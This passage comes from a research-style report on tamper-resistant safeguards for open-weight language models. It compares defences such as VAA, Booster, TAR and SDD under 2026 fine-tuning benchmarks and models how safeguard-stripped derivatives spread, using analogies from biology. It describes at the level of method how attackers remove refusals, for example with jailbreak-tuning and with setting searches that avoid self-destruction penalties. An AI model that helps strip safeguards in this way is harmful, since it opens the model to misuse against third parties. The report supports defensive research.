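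An attacker can also undo the replacement once and then share the unlocked copy. The researchers estimate that undoing it takes about as much computation as applying the lock, which for Qwen3-0.6B took 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. That is only about seven times the computation used in one of the fine-tuning attacks that Qi and colleagues ran on TAR.

### The price of blocking harmless adaptation

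One of the main reasons to want a model's weights is to adapt the model. A hospital may want to train it on its own records, and speakers of a small language may want it to work better in that language. Sakamoto and colleagues point out that a locked model keeps the other advantages of open weights, since people can still inspect it and run it on their own machines. That is enough for someone who mainly wants privacy, but for the hospital, a locked model could be less useful than a closed one whose owner sells fine-tuning as a service.

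SpecDef may also cause problems for people who never fine-tune. Many of them compress a model by storing its weights with fewer digits, so that it fits on a home computer. Rosati and colleagues tried compression as a way around SpecDef and found that it immediately made the model numerically unstable. They present this as a failed attack, but honest users would face the same problem. The benchmark scores don't reflect it because they were measured on uncompressed models.

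Rosati and colleagues think such locks are useful mainly for preventing accidents, such as the loss of refusals during harmless fine-tuning. SpecDef would prevent that accident only by blocking the fine-tuning itself. The person who wanted a school tutor would get a broken model and have to choose another or look for an unlocked copy, which would be just as easy to make harmful as a model that never had a lock. A general lock also gives everyone who wants to adapt the model a reason to break it.

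In their 2025 workshop paper, Rosati and colleagues compare training locks to digital rights management, the technical protection on films and music. Some countries make it illegal to break this protection, even when it is easy to break. A similar law might deter companies and large hosting sites, but anonymous attackers would have less to fear from it.

Rosati and colleagues suggest that future methods could link high curvature to particular kinds of data, so that only training on that data becomes slow. Harmless fine-tuning would still work, but developers would again have to decide in advance what to block.

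## 2026: longer attacks and common tests

Until 2026, most of the evidence on these defences came from their own developers, who used different models, attack data and measures of harm. The 2024 retests by Qi and colleagues covered only two defences. In 2026, three research groups each ran a common set of attacks on a larger set of models. One group trained on harmful data for longer than most developers had, another searched for the most effective attack on each model, and the third measured safety and ability at intervals during an attack.

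### Four templates for fifteen defences

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower and colleagues sort fifteen defences by the loss each one minimises. All fifteen include an ordinary alignment loss, L_align, to keep the released model safe and useful, but they differ in how they account for a future attacker. In the formulas below, L_h is harmful loss, L_c is capability loss, and α, β and λ weight the terms.

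- A robust-basin defence minimises max L_align(θ + δ) + λL_c(θ), where the maximum covers every disturbance δ in a limited set. The model should stay safe under the worst of them.
- An information-removal defence minimises L_align(θ) − βL_h(θ) + αR(θ), where R falls as the model's activations on harmful text lose their structure.
- A look-ahead defence minimises L_align(θ) + λR(θ′), where θ′ is the weights after a simulated attack. R can penalise harmfulness at that point, as in TAR, or remaining ability, as in CTRAP.
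- A coupling defence minimises L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ), where the second term is meant to make harmful training damage ordinary performance.

| Template | What the defence prepares for | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | Disturbances of limited size | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote |
| Information removal | The harmful representations present during defence training | RepNoise, KT-IPA |
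| Look-ahead | A short simulated attack | MLAC, TAR, Booster, Antibody, CTRAP, KT-IPA |
| Coupling | A conflict between harmful and ordinary training on chosen data | SEAM, SDD |

Vaccine disturbs a model's activations during safety training so that the model learns to answer safely despite the disturbance. T-Vaccine does this only in selected layers, and SAM-unlearning disturbs the weights during unlearning. Without any training, LoX strengthens the main changes that alignment made to the weights. AntiDote trains the model against a second network that produces harmful LoRA corrections. Antibody is designed to keep a refusal likely after one simulated harmful step, and KT-IPA combines scrambled activations with simulated attacks.

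Booster also simulates one step. If g is the gradient of harmful loss and α is the length of the step, it penalises

L_h(θ) − L_h(θ − αg/‖g‖) ≈ α‖g‖.

The left side is how much the step would help an attacker. For a short step, this is roughly proportional to the size of the gradient, so Booster makes harmful loss nearly flat around the released weights.

Zloczower and colleagues argue that each template protects only against attackers who stay within assumed limits, and that nothing enforces those limits after release. Suppose a robust-basin defence covers all weight changes up to length 1. An attacker who moves 0.01 per step in a steady direction leaves the protected region after 100 steps. Similarly, a gradient that Booster has made small at the released weights may be large a few hundred steps away.

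This argument explains why resistance can fade but doesn't predict when. TAR trained against simulated attacks of 64 steps but withstood 1,000 in one of its developers' tests, so protection can extend well beyond the attack length used in training. The templates also overlap, since one simulated training step is itself a small disturbance of the weights. A version of the survey titled *One Step to the Side* lists AntiDote as a look-ahead defence.

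### VAA and its original tests

*Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (VAA; Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) later produced the clearest exception to the general pattern of failure. The researchers found that harmful fine-tuning undoes what a model learned from some safety-training examples but not others. Many of the same examples were affected whichever task they mixed with the harmful data. Ordinary safety training minimises the average loss, so it can neglect these examples if they are a minority. VAA gives them more weight in three stages.

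1. The defender fine-tunes an aligned model on Alpaca with 10% harmful data and repeatedly checks its answers to the safety examples. An example counts as vulnerable if its answer ever turns harmful.
2. The defender then runs safety training with the examples split into a vulnerable group and a second group for the rest. A sampler learns to choose whichever group the model is currently handling worse.
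3. For each batch, the software finds the disturbance ε = α∇ℓ/‖∇ℓ‖, which moves the weights a distance α in the direction that raises the group's loss ℓ fastest. Training minimises (1 − λ)ℓ(θ) + λℓ(θ + ε), and λ rises from 0 to 1 as it proceeds.

The original attacks were small, with most making five passes through 1,000 training examples, 100 of them harmful. Averaged over four tasks, the attacked VAA model gave harmful answers to 24.8% of harmful requests, compared with 31.3% for Vaccine, the next-best defence, and 34.5% for ordinary safety training. After fine-tuning on harmless film reviews alone, the rates were 12.4% with VAA and 23.1% without it.

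Splitting the examples into groups seems to matter, since the harmful share on the film-review task rose from 20.0% to 26.4% without it. The groups the researchers identified with a Llama model also worked for Qwen2.5-7B, which supports the claim that some examples are fragile in general.

Chen and colleagues designed VAA for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data. They concede that it doesn't fully prevent the loss of safety and that its protection weakens as the share of harmful data grows.

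### Seventy-two attacks on defended models

Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the fifteen defences: Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD. They applied each one to Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B. They then attacked each of the 24 defended models at three learning rates, for 72 runs, and attacked the four undefended models in the same way.

Every attack used LoRA and made three passes through 9,000 harmful BeaverTails examples, for 3,375 steps in total. The model therefore processed harmful examples 27,000 times, compared with 500 times in a typical test of VAA by its developers. The researchers saved 21 versions of the model along the way and measured two things in each:

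- Harmfulness is the average score that a judge model called StrongREJECT gave to answers to 1,000 new harmful requests. The judge rates each answer from 0 to 1 by how useful it would be to the person asking.
- Capability is average accuracy on 600 questions from four general tests, including MMLU.

In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The increase averaged 0.372 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, after about as much training as it took in the undefended model.

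The defences performed worst on Llama-3.1. At the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended with harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. Even the two self-destruction defences, CTRAP and SDD, made almost no difference.

### Attacks that failed or cost capability

Other attacks did less well for the attacker. These four results are all for the highest learning rate.

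| Defence and model | Harmfulness | Capability, release to end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | Never exceeded 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

On Llama-2 defended with Vaccine, the attacker gained on both measures. Harmful training raised the general test score by almost nine points, whereas a capability penalty would have lowered it. The training may have undone some damage from the defence or made the model better at answering in the expected form.

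CTRAP degraded Zephyr somewhat, but far less than its developers intended, which was for the model to collapse. After the attack, Zephyr was about as harmful as the undefended Llama-3.1 was after it was attacked too.

VAA on Qwen3 came closer to binding the safeguard to general ability. The model lost 44% of its capability score, ending at about the level of guessing, and at the two lower learning rates capability also fell as harmfulness rose. VAA was not designed to have this effect, since it has no term that penalises ability after an attack. Part of the loss may come from Qwen3-8B itself, which lost most of its MMLU-Pro accuracy under a careless attack even without a defence.

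Only Zephyr with VAA stayed almost harmless at all three learning rates, and it had already lost much of its general ability before the attack. That loss alone probably doesn't explain VAA's success. The StrongREJECT judge rates usefulness, so a damaged model might score low on harmfulness because its answers are useless, but Llama-2 with Vaccine started with a similar capability score and still became quite harmful. VAA gave no lasting protection on Llama-3.1 at the highest rate, so its resistance depended heavily on the model, for reasons the study doesn't identify.

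### Limits of the 72 runs

Each run used a single random seed. The earlier retests had shown that changing the seed could change the outcome of an attack, so one successful defence on Zephyr is weaker evidence than a similar result over several seeds would be. Zloczower and colleagues also say they can't tell whether VAA would survive a longer attack.

Zloczower and colleagues did not test SEAM, TAR or RepNoise, or any other information-removal defence. SDD was the only coupling defence in the study, and its method has little in common with SEAM's opposed gradients. The results therefore don't establish that SEAM fails under longer training, although they give a reason to test it. The study also adapted SAM-unlearning, which its developers had used to remove hazardous biology, to protect refusals instead.

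The capability measure also has two weaknesses. The researchers had used the same 600 questions to choose the settings for four of the six defences, which could inflate the defended models' starting scores. The measure is an average over four tests, so it can hide a large loss on one of them.

The design also favoured the defences in other ways. All the attacks trained only on harmful answers, with nothing to preserve general ability, and the researchers didn't search for the best settings for each defence. *One Step to the Side* reports that attacks which also aimed to preserve general ability broke every defence they were tried on. This agrees with the calculation for SEAM, in which an attacker who considers both losses can often lower them together.

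Zloczower and colleagues recommend that developers keep measuring a defence as the attack continues, report capability alongside harmfulness, and attack an undefended model in the same way for comparison. SDD's original tests of general ability lacked that comparison.

### TamperBench: searching for the best attack

A fixed attack may fail because its settings don't suit a particular model. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to address this. They tested 21 open-weight models, some with defences, against nine kinds of tampering. Six were harmful fine-tuning, two were harmless fine-tuning, and one disturbed the model's internal representations without changing its weights.

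For each model and each kind of fine-tuning, the software tried 40 combinations of settings, using earlier results to choose the next combination. It then discarded every attack that lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy by more than 10% and kept the most harmful of the rest. Harmfulness was again measured with StrongREJECT, this time with GPT-4o-mini judging whether the model refused and how specific and convincing its answer was.

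This selection rule directly tests for an entangled safeguard. If removing a safeguard always substantially reduced a model's ability, every harmful version would exceed the 10% limit, and only harmless ones would remain. However, the rule compares each model with its own state before the attack, so a defence that has already ruined the model can appear to resist tampering.

Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights averaged between 0.82 and 0.85 after the harmful attacks, and the most effective attack on each reached 0.86 to 0.90. In smaller trials, attacks brought Qwen3-32B to 0.88 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, so these larger models were no safer.

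Jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to comply when a request uses a particular kind of wording, was usually the most effective kind of attack. One form of it produced the highest score for 14 of the 21 models. But its average score of 0.84 was only slightly higher than the 0.82 for ordinary full fine-tuning and 0.81 for LoRA, so a defender couldn't gain much by blocking jailbreak-tuning alone.

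The score combines a model's willingness to answer with its skill, so rankings of model families need careful reading. After the attacks, Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 and Qwen3-8B-Base 0.84, though they refused almost equally often (12% and 10% of requests). The smaller model scored lower mainly because it wrote worse answers. Chat versions of Qwen3 were generally less harmful after the attacks than their pretrained originals, while chat versions of Llama 3 were slightly more harmful. At 8 billion weights, both Llama versions refused equally often, but the chat version's answers were a little more detailed and convincing.

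### A changing verdict on the defences

The Triplet defence trains a model to represent harmful requests so similarly that it can't easily give a specific answer to any of them. Hossain and colleagues first described Triplet as a leading defence, then, in a later ICLR workshop abstract, as often the most robust defence and the best at preserving capability.

The team's full results no longer support that ranking. After the harmful attacks, the Triplet model averaged 0.85, the same as the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its worst score was 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. Triplet helped more against harmless fine-tuning, averaging 0.26 afterward compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. It may therefore prevent some accidental loss of the safeguard, but it gives almost no protection against someone trying to remove it.

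TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, more than Triplet did, but the released TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of its answers were marked wrong only because of their format, since it failed to give an answer letter 22% of the time. When a second model graded the answers by meaning, the score rose to 24%, so most of the loss came from wrong answers rather than formatting.

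TAR's apparent resistance also depended on the judge. With a different StrongREJECT judge, a small model trained to score harmfulness, the attacked TAR model averaged only 0.41, compared with 0.76 for the undefended one. After harmful tampering, 38% of the TAR model's answers contained refusals, compared with 10% without the defence. But a model with so little general ability is poor evidence that developers can protect refusals without an unacceptable loss of ability.

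The team then applied seven defences to each of three models: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The results on the last two were as follows:

- Booster, Triplet, SDD and RSN-Tune, which trains only the neurons linked to safety, ended within 0.04 of the undefended model's average harmfulness.
- TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but had no effect on Qwen3-8B.

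T-Vaccine and CTRL (which rewrites training data into more predictable text) cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy from around 40% to below 10%, yet average harmfulness after attack was still at least 0.70. For CTRL, ordinary training on the same data caused similar damage, so the method itself may not be the cause.

The SDD result matters most for the idea of a self-destructing model, because it shows that attackers can avoid the destruction. When Hossain and colleagues checked their version of SDD, the model's general ability fell after fine-tuning on 50 and 100 harmful examples, much as SDD's developers had reported. But their search found other settings that made the model about as harmful as an undefended one while keeping at least 90% of its MMLU-Pro accuracy.

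These comparisons may understate what the defences can do, since the team mostly used the settings from the original papers. They had to raise SDD's learning rate fortyfold to see much effect, and they couldn't confirm that RSN-Tune worked even with its developers' code. They therefore tuned two defences, Booster and a simplified version of TAR, against a weak attack with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. The tuned Booster lowered harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, and the simplified TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After the full LoRA attack, harmfulness was still 0.82 or above for every version of both defences.

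Such defences may therefore help when someone's data accidentally includes a few harmful examples. TamperBench covers only defences that protect a model's refusals, so its results don't apply to models that never learned the hazardous material.

In a comparison of 48 combinations of model and attack, changes in harmfulness and general ability were only loosely related. The rank correlation between the change in StrongREJECT score and the change in MMLU-Pro accuracy was −0.39, where −1 would mean that larger increases in harmfulness always came with larger losses of ability. Attacks often reduced general ability, but the size of the loss varied widely from one attack to another.

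### TamperTest: safety times capability

A measurement at the end of an attack gives the same result whether a safeguard failed after 50 steps or 450. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, propose a score that takes the whole attack into account. Safety at step t is the share of questions the model gets wrong on the biology part of WMDP. Capability is its average accuracy on MMLU, TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions) and ARC (school science questions). They multiply the two at each step and add up the results:

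TRI = ∫ Safety(t) × Capability(t) dt,

where TRI stands for tamper resistance integral and t runs from 0 to the end of the attack. Their published values all lie between 0 and 1, which suggests that they divide the total by the number of steps.

Consider two imaginary models that both start with a safety of 0.7 and a capability of 0.6, so that the product is 0.42. After 500 steps, both have a safety of 0.3 and the same capability, for a product of 0.18. The first model holds out until step 400 and then declines steadily, while the second declines over the first 100 steps and stays there. The average during either decline is 0.30, so their scores are:

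- first model: (400 × 0.42 + 100 × 0.30) / 500 = 0.396
- second model: (100 × 0.30 + 400 × 0.18) / 500 = 0.204

The score correctly favours the model that resisted longer, but it works badly for self-destruction defences. Suppose an attack leaves a model guessing on every test, with a safety of 0.75 and a capability of 0.25. The product is 0.19, almost the same as the 0.18 for a model that has recovered its hazardous knowledge and kept its ability, even though only the second model is useful to the attacker. This follows from Dahlgren and Muhamed's definition, under which a tamper-resistant model should lose little general ability during an attack. An entangled safeguard is meant to make the model lose much of that ability.

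They ran four attacks of 500 steps on eleven models, testing them every 100 steps.

| Model | Average of safety × capability |
|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, undefended | 0.358 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, undefended | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, undefended | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B with representation rerouting | 0.297 |
| Llama 3 8B with TAR | 0.145 |

Latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to behave safely while its activations are disturbed, ranked first among the three defences. It beat the undefended model by only 0.005, and the two models come from different Llama versions. Halving the attack's batch size changed the undefended model's score by 0.022, and each test had only 100 questions, so the ranking can't establish that the defence helped.

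Phi-3-Mini's first place shows another problem with treating the score as a measure of defences, since an undefended model can do well if it had little knowledge of hazardous biology to begin with. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest, but didn't test, that Phi-3-Mini's carefully selected and synthetic training data might explain the result, which would fit the findings on pretraining filters.

TAR ranked last because the model lost ability, as in TamperBench. Its average capability was only 0.144, though its average safety was 0.917. (The paper's text gives TAR's overall score as 0.161, but the ranking lists 0.145.) A safety of 0.917 means the model answered only about 8% of the WMDP questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%. Missing knowledge can't explain a score that far below chance, so the model probably often failed to give a valid answer.

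All three comparisons mainly concern fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that some safeguards designed to withstand fine-tuning also failed against tampering that needs no training.

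## How a removal penalty would change which derivatives spread

No defence in the 2026 comparisons reliably made a model lose general ability when an attacker removed its safeguard. If a future defence did, its value would depend largely on people who never attack a model themselves but can download a stripped derivative, meaning one whose safeguard somebody else has deliberately removed. One person has to do the work of removing the safeguard only once, but every copy of the derivative would carry the capability penalty. A simple model of how people choose which derivative to download shows why this difference matters. Its numbers are illustrative assumptions, not estimates.

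### One user's choice

Let an unrestricted model with its full ability have a value of 1 to some user. Let s be the value of the safeguarded version to the same user, k the share of value lost to the capability penalty, and c the removal cost in the same units. If n users share that cost equally, the stripped derivative is the better choice when

1 − k − c/n > s.

Suppose a value of 1 is worth $200 and removal costs $10,000, so c is 50. Suppose also that refusals bother a user only occasionally, so s is 0.8. Acting alone, this user would have to spend $10,000 for an improvement worth $40. Spread over 50,000 copies, the cost is 20 cents each, too little to affect the decision.

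Without a capability penalty, removing the safeguards is worthwhile once more than 250 users share the cost. A defence that made removal a hundred times as expensive would raise that number to 25,000, but with 50,000 copies each user's share would still be only $20. A penalty of 0.1 only doubles the required number of users to 500. With a penalty of 0.3, removal isn't worthwhile for any number of users, even if it is free, because the derivative is worth 0.7 and the safeguarded model is worth 0.8. To deter removal when the audience is large, the penalty k has to exceed 1 − s, where s is the value of the safeguarded model.

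One person or company usually pays the full cost of removing a model's safeguards, and others copy the result. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes one case, in which Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned a stripped version of a Mistral model and other people then published 73 repackaged copies. Removal cost therefore matters mainly because it affects how many people are willing to be the first to pay. If 5,000 people have the skill and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being willing to pay, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. If a higher cost cuts each person's chance to one in ten thousand, the figure falls to 39%. Removal cost could thus prevent a stripped derivative from appearing at all, but only if it is so high that hardly anyone is willing to pay.

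### What happens to the copies

The replicator equation, a standard tool of evolutionary theory, describes how types with different payoffs change in frequency. Let x be the share of users who have the stripped derivative. If each version gains users in proportion to its current share and its value, the share in the next round is

x′ = x(1 − k) / [x(1 − k) + (1 − x)s].

Each round therefore multiplies the ratio of stripped to safeguarded copies by (1 − k)/s. When s is 0.8, this factor is 1.25 without a penalty, 1.125 with a penalty of 0.1 and 0.875 with a penalty of 0.3. The table starts with 1% of users on the stripped derivative.

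| Share using the stripped derivative | Round 10 | Round 20 | Round 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.6% | 46.7% | 89.1% |
| No penalty, but the derivative arrives five rounds late | 3.0% | 22.3% | 72.8% |
| Penalty of 0.1 | 3.2% | 9.6% | 25.7% |
| Penalty of 0.3 | 0.27% | 0.07% | 0.02% |

The second row shows what happens when the safeguard takes someone five rounds to remove. The derivative starts spreading later, but it then spreads at the same rate and reaches the same final share of users. A penalty of 0.1 slows the spread for as long as people copy the model, so the derivative takes 39 rounds to reach half the users instead of 21. Only the penalty of 0.3 reverses the spread.

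A single value of s hides the differences between users that matter most for safety. Suppose 49,000 people find refusals mildly annoying, with s at 0.9, and 1,000 want material that the safeguarded model always refuses, with s at 0.1. A penalty of 0.2 would keep the first group on the safeguarded version. The second group would still gain a great deal from the stripped one, even if its members bore the whole removal cost, which would be only $10 each. Deterring them would take a penalty above about 0.85, close to the complete collapse that SEAM produced under strong attacks. A moderate penalty would therefore mostly affect people who posed little danger.

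Losing ordinary users could still affect the users who remain. 10a Labs found that some accounts that compress stripped models for home computers do so at users' request. If fewer ordinary users asked, a derivative might get fewer copies, fixes and convenient tools, which would inconvenience the remaining users but not stop them.

The adoption model also assumes that people choose one version, but a user with enough disk space can keep both. Suppose the safeguarded model handles 80% of a user's tasks and refuses the rest. With a penalty of 0.3, a user who sends only the refused tasks to the stripped derivative gets a total value of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94, compared with 0.8 from the safeguarded model alone and 0.7 from the derivative alone. For this user, the penalty makes help on refused tasks 30% less valuable but doesn't prevent adoption of the derivative. For tasks that need expert ability,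 that reduction could matter more than limiting the derivative's spread.

### Repair, rival models and damage at release

Further training can turn a penalty back into a removal cost. If a penalty of 0.3 costs 50,000 users $60 each, they lose $3 million in total, so a $1 million repair that works for every copy is worth making if somebody will pay for it. Even a partial repair that lowers the penalty from 0.3 to just under 0.2 is enough for the derivative to start spreading again. The failed attempt to repair a SEAM model is encouraging but narrow evidence that such repairs may be difficult. People who modify models can also merge them, which needs no training. 10a Labs describes merges that blend stripped models with others to improve abilities such as reasoning. Whether a merge could restore a model that had collapsed under attack is an open question.

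A rival model without the safeguard limits the penalty. Let q be the value of the best stripped derivative of any unprotected model. Users will compare the safeguarded version with whichever is larger, 1 − k or q. If q is 0.95, raising k above 0.05 has no effect, and users lose at most 5% of the value even under a perfect self-destruction defence. Switching appears to be easy. By 10a Labs' count, Chinese models' share of new repositories linked to safeguard removal rose from 1% to 55% between early 2024 and mid-2025, apparently because Alibaba's Qwen models had become widely used rather than because people preferred Chinese models as such.

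The ceiling can fall over time because old unprotected models, though still available, become less valuable compared with newer ones. If every leading open-weight developer adopted an entangled safeguard and their models then improved until q was 0.7, the penalty would begin to deter the user with s at 0.8. A single developer that kept up with the others without adopting such a safeguard would prevent this.

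Unlike a removal penalty, damage that a defence does at release does not discourage removal. If the defence lowers the value of every version of the model by d, the stripped derivative is worth 1 − d − k and the safeguarded version s − d, so d cancels out when users compare the two. But the damage makes the model less competitive with other developers' models. If d were 0.1, an ordinary user who never meets a refusal would leave the protected model, worth 1 − d = 0.9, for a rival worth 0.95. TAR did damage of this kind, and so does a lock on all fine-tuning, for anyone who needs to adapt the model. If such users move to an unprotected model, its derivatives gain the larger community.

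### When nobody is trying to remove the safeguard

Most of these difficulties disappear when fine-tuning removes safeguards by accident. Someone who fine-tunes a model to be a school tutor gains nothing by switching to another base model, and a defence only has to work on the typical fine-tuning recipe, not the worst one.

Small improvements compound because people build derivatives on other derivatives. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for publishing open models, and found family trees with many generations. If each round of fine-tuning has a probability m of weakening the safeguard, and nobody restores it, the share of derivatives that still have it intact after g generations is (1 − m)ᵍ.

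| Chance of loss per generation | Intact after 1 generation | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 49% | 34% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 81% | 73% |

The chance of loss in the first row is close to the share of harmless fine-tuning runs in which Cao and colleagues saw refusals clearly weaken. However, those runs measured weakened safeguards rather than missing ones, and they were not a sample of what people publish. Halving the chance of loss would leave about three times as many second-generation derivatives with their safeguards intact. A defence could achieve this even if a determined attacker could break it in under an hour.

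Averages over derivatives can mislead because some are downloaded more than others. If one derivative accounts for half of all use, an accidental loss of its safeguard matters as much as accidental losses in all the others combined. Users who dislike refusals may also prefer a derivative that lost its safeguard by chance, and it will then spread just as a deliberately stripped one would, without incurring the removal penalty.

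Defenders can also share repairs. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) use an aligned chat model to calculate a small weight patch once, which anyone can then attach to that model's derivatives without further training. They tested it on eight models related to Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Before the patch, these scored on average 4.9 points below the original on safety, and the patch raised the average by about 8.5 points. However, the eight include the pretrained model from which Meta made the chat version, and without it the average loss is 3.1 points. One of the eight was 6.2 points safer than the original. The patch is as easy to remove as to attach, so it suits only cooperative users, and Han and Takahashi don't claim that it withstands informed attackers.

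### Slime moulds and breakable links

Evolutionary biologists have argued for two decades over a similar arrangement. When one gene influences several traits, which is called pleiotropy, it can bind a trait that benefits the group to one that benefits the individual. Foster, Shaulsky and colleagues (2004), in *Pleiotropy as a mechanism to stabilize cooperation*, studied the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum*, whose cells gather into a stalk topped with spores. The stalk cells die and the spores reproduce, so a cell that ignored the chemical signal to join the stalk should have an advantage. Cells without the gene *dimA* do ignore the signal, but when they mixed with normal cells, they failed to get into the spores and lost more than they gained. Foster and colleagues proposed that links like this can stabilise cooperation.

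The stalk plays the part of the safeguard here, and entry into the spores that of general ability. dos Santos, Ghoul and West (2018), in *Pleiotropy, cooperation, and the social evolution of genetic architecture*, tested the proposal with a mathematical model in which cells can make a substance that helps their whole group. Making it costs a cell C and yields a benefit B, shared equally among N cells. If r is the relatedness of the group's members, natural selection favours production when

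r(N − 1)B/N > C − B/N.

If production is tied to a private trait worth D, a cell that stops producing the substance also loses D, and the right-hand side falls to C − B/N − D. In a group of ten with r = 0.5 and B = C = 0.5, the left side is 0.225 and the right side is 0.45 without D, so selection works against cooperation. With D at 0.4, the right side drops to 0.05 and selection favors cooperation. D plays the same role as k in the model of derivatives.

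That result holds only if no mutation can separate the two traits. When dos Santos and colleagues let mutations break the link in simulations, cooperation survived only where relatedness would have sustained it anyway. A cell without the private trait could not reproduce, but the harshness of that penalty did not matter once cells could avoid it. Similarly, a self-destruction defence that causes total collapse on one route to a harmful model gives little protection if another route avoids the collapse, as some of TamperBench's attacks on SDD did.

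Even a breakable link meant that fewer cheats appeared in the short term, because they needed one mutation to separate the traits and another to drop the cooperative one. Similarly, a breakable link between a model's safeguards and capabilities would make the safeguards harder to remove, but derivatives without them would face no lasting penalty. A link that cannot break favours any trait attached to it, even one that harms the whole group. A developer with a working method of entanglement could likewise use it to protect political censorship or hidden advertising.

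Two replies defend a larger role for pleiotropy. In *Pleiotropy and synergistic cooperation*, Queller (2019) points out that some kinds of cooperation are advantageous only once they are common. If cooperators each give up 1 unit of benefit, and two unrelated cooperators who meet each gain an extra 4, cooperators do better than cheats once they exceed a quarter of the population. A temporary pleiotropic link can carry them past that point, after which they no longer need it. Something similar could happen with models, since a widely used model attracts tools and guides that make it more useful. Even a temporary removal penalty might then let a safeguarded version become the standard choice. Queller adds that a temporary link can also carry cheats past a threshold of their own, and a stripped derivative that became popular first would likewise benefit from its popularity.

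In *Pleiotropic constraints promote the evolution of cooperation in cellular groups*, Bentley, Yates and colleagues (2022) object that the groups simulated by dos Santos and colleagues did not live long enough. In their own model, cheats made up a quarter of a group by about day 25 when the traits were not linked, and by day 40 when half of the relevant mutations disabled both traits. With a perfect link, cheats were still below a quarter after 50 days. Groups with many cheats function badly and leave fewer descendants, so groups with links replace them, even though mutations can undo the links.

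This mechanism depends on cheating harming the group in which it happens. Stripped derivatives mostly don't harm the people who share and improve the model. If someone uses one for fraud, for example, the victims are usually outsiders. Dos Santos and colleagues' version of the argument is therefore the better guide to derivatives, whichever side is right about microbes.

### Genes that share the same DNA

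Genetic engineers have built such links on purpose. Cells read DNA in groups of three letters, so starting one letter later yields a different protein, and one stretch of DNA can in principle encode two. *Generative Models for Synthetic Biology* (Blazejewski, 2020) describes software that redesigns two genes to overlap in this way, so a mutation in the shared stretch can damage both. Tomasz Blazejewski developed the software with Hsing-I Ho and Harris Wang, and they first published it in *Science* in 2019.

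The team overlapped *ilvA*, which bacteria need to make the nutrient isoleucine, with *acpP*, which they need to live. They then tried every possible change to each of 30 three-letter groups in the overlap. Of these mutations, 12.5% slowed growth severely, but practically none did when the bacteria had a spare copy of *acpP* elsewhere. The spare copy corresponds to an unprotected rival model, or to a second model kept for ordinary work, because anyone who can get the essential function from another source escapes the penalty.

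In another design the team overlapped *ilvA* with a gene for a toxin, to stop *ilvA* from spreading to other bacteria. Transfer to cells without the antidote fell more than 2,700-fold. The few recipients that survived still could not make isoleucine, and those whose DNA the team examined had mutations in the overlapping genes. This is very close to what an entangled safeguard is supposed to achieve, since breaking the protection also broke *ilvA*.

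Longer experiments revealed weaknesses. Chlebek, Leonard and colleagues (2023), in *Prolonging genetic circuit stability through adaptive evolution of overlapping genes*, placed a different toxin gene inside *ilvA* in a soil bacterium and supplied the antidote. The toxin still burdened the cells, and mutants that lost it grew faster. When the researchers added isoleucine to the medium, so the cells no longer needed *ilvA*, it took about 22 generations on average for over 10% of cells to escape the toxin. When the cells had to make their own isoleucine, seven of ten lineages passed 10% by about generation 113, and the other three still had not at generation 132. In three of the seven, the sampled bacteria had deleted the toxin gene entirely and could still make isoleucine, because they didn't need the end of the enzyme that overlapped with the toxin. A safeguard in an AI model would fail in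 the same way if it were tied to abilities that an attacker can do without.

Better engineering can close some of these gaps. In *Genetic Entanglement Enables Ultrastable Biocontainment in the Mammalian Gut*, Foo, Uruthirapathy and colleagues (2025) overlapped the gene for an enzyme that destroys engineered DNA with the gene for a toxin's antidote. By lengthening the overlap, adjusting the toxin and removing a spot where stray DNA tended to insert itself, they cut escapes from about one cell in 100,000 to fewer than one in 10 billion. In a population of a billion cells, that would mean probably no escapes instead of 10,000. Partway through this work, after the team had removed the vulnerable spot, 28 of the 30 insertions they found in escaped cells were outside the protected gene, in the DNA that the enzyme was meant to cut. Attackers who edit a model's weights directly, instead of fine-tuning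 it, also target what the safeguard doesn't protect.

### Where the analogy fails

A bacterial escape rate of one in 10 billion has no direct equivalent for models, because it describes random mutations, and an attacker who understands the link between safeguard and capability won't make changes at random. A bacterium also has to survive every step on the way to an escape, while a person can work for weeks on a model that is useless in the meantime, measuring the result of each change and returning to the original download if an attempt fails.

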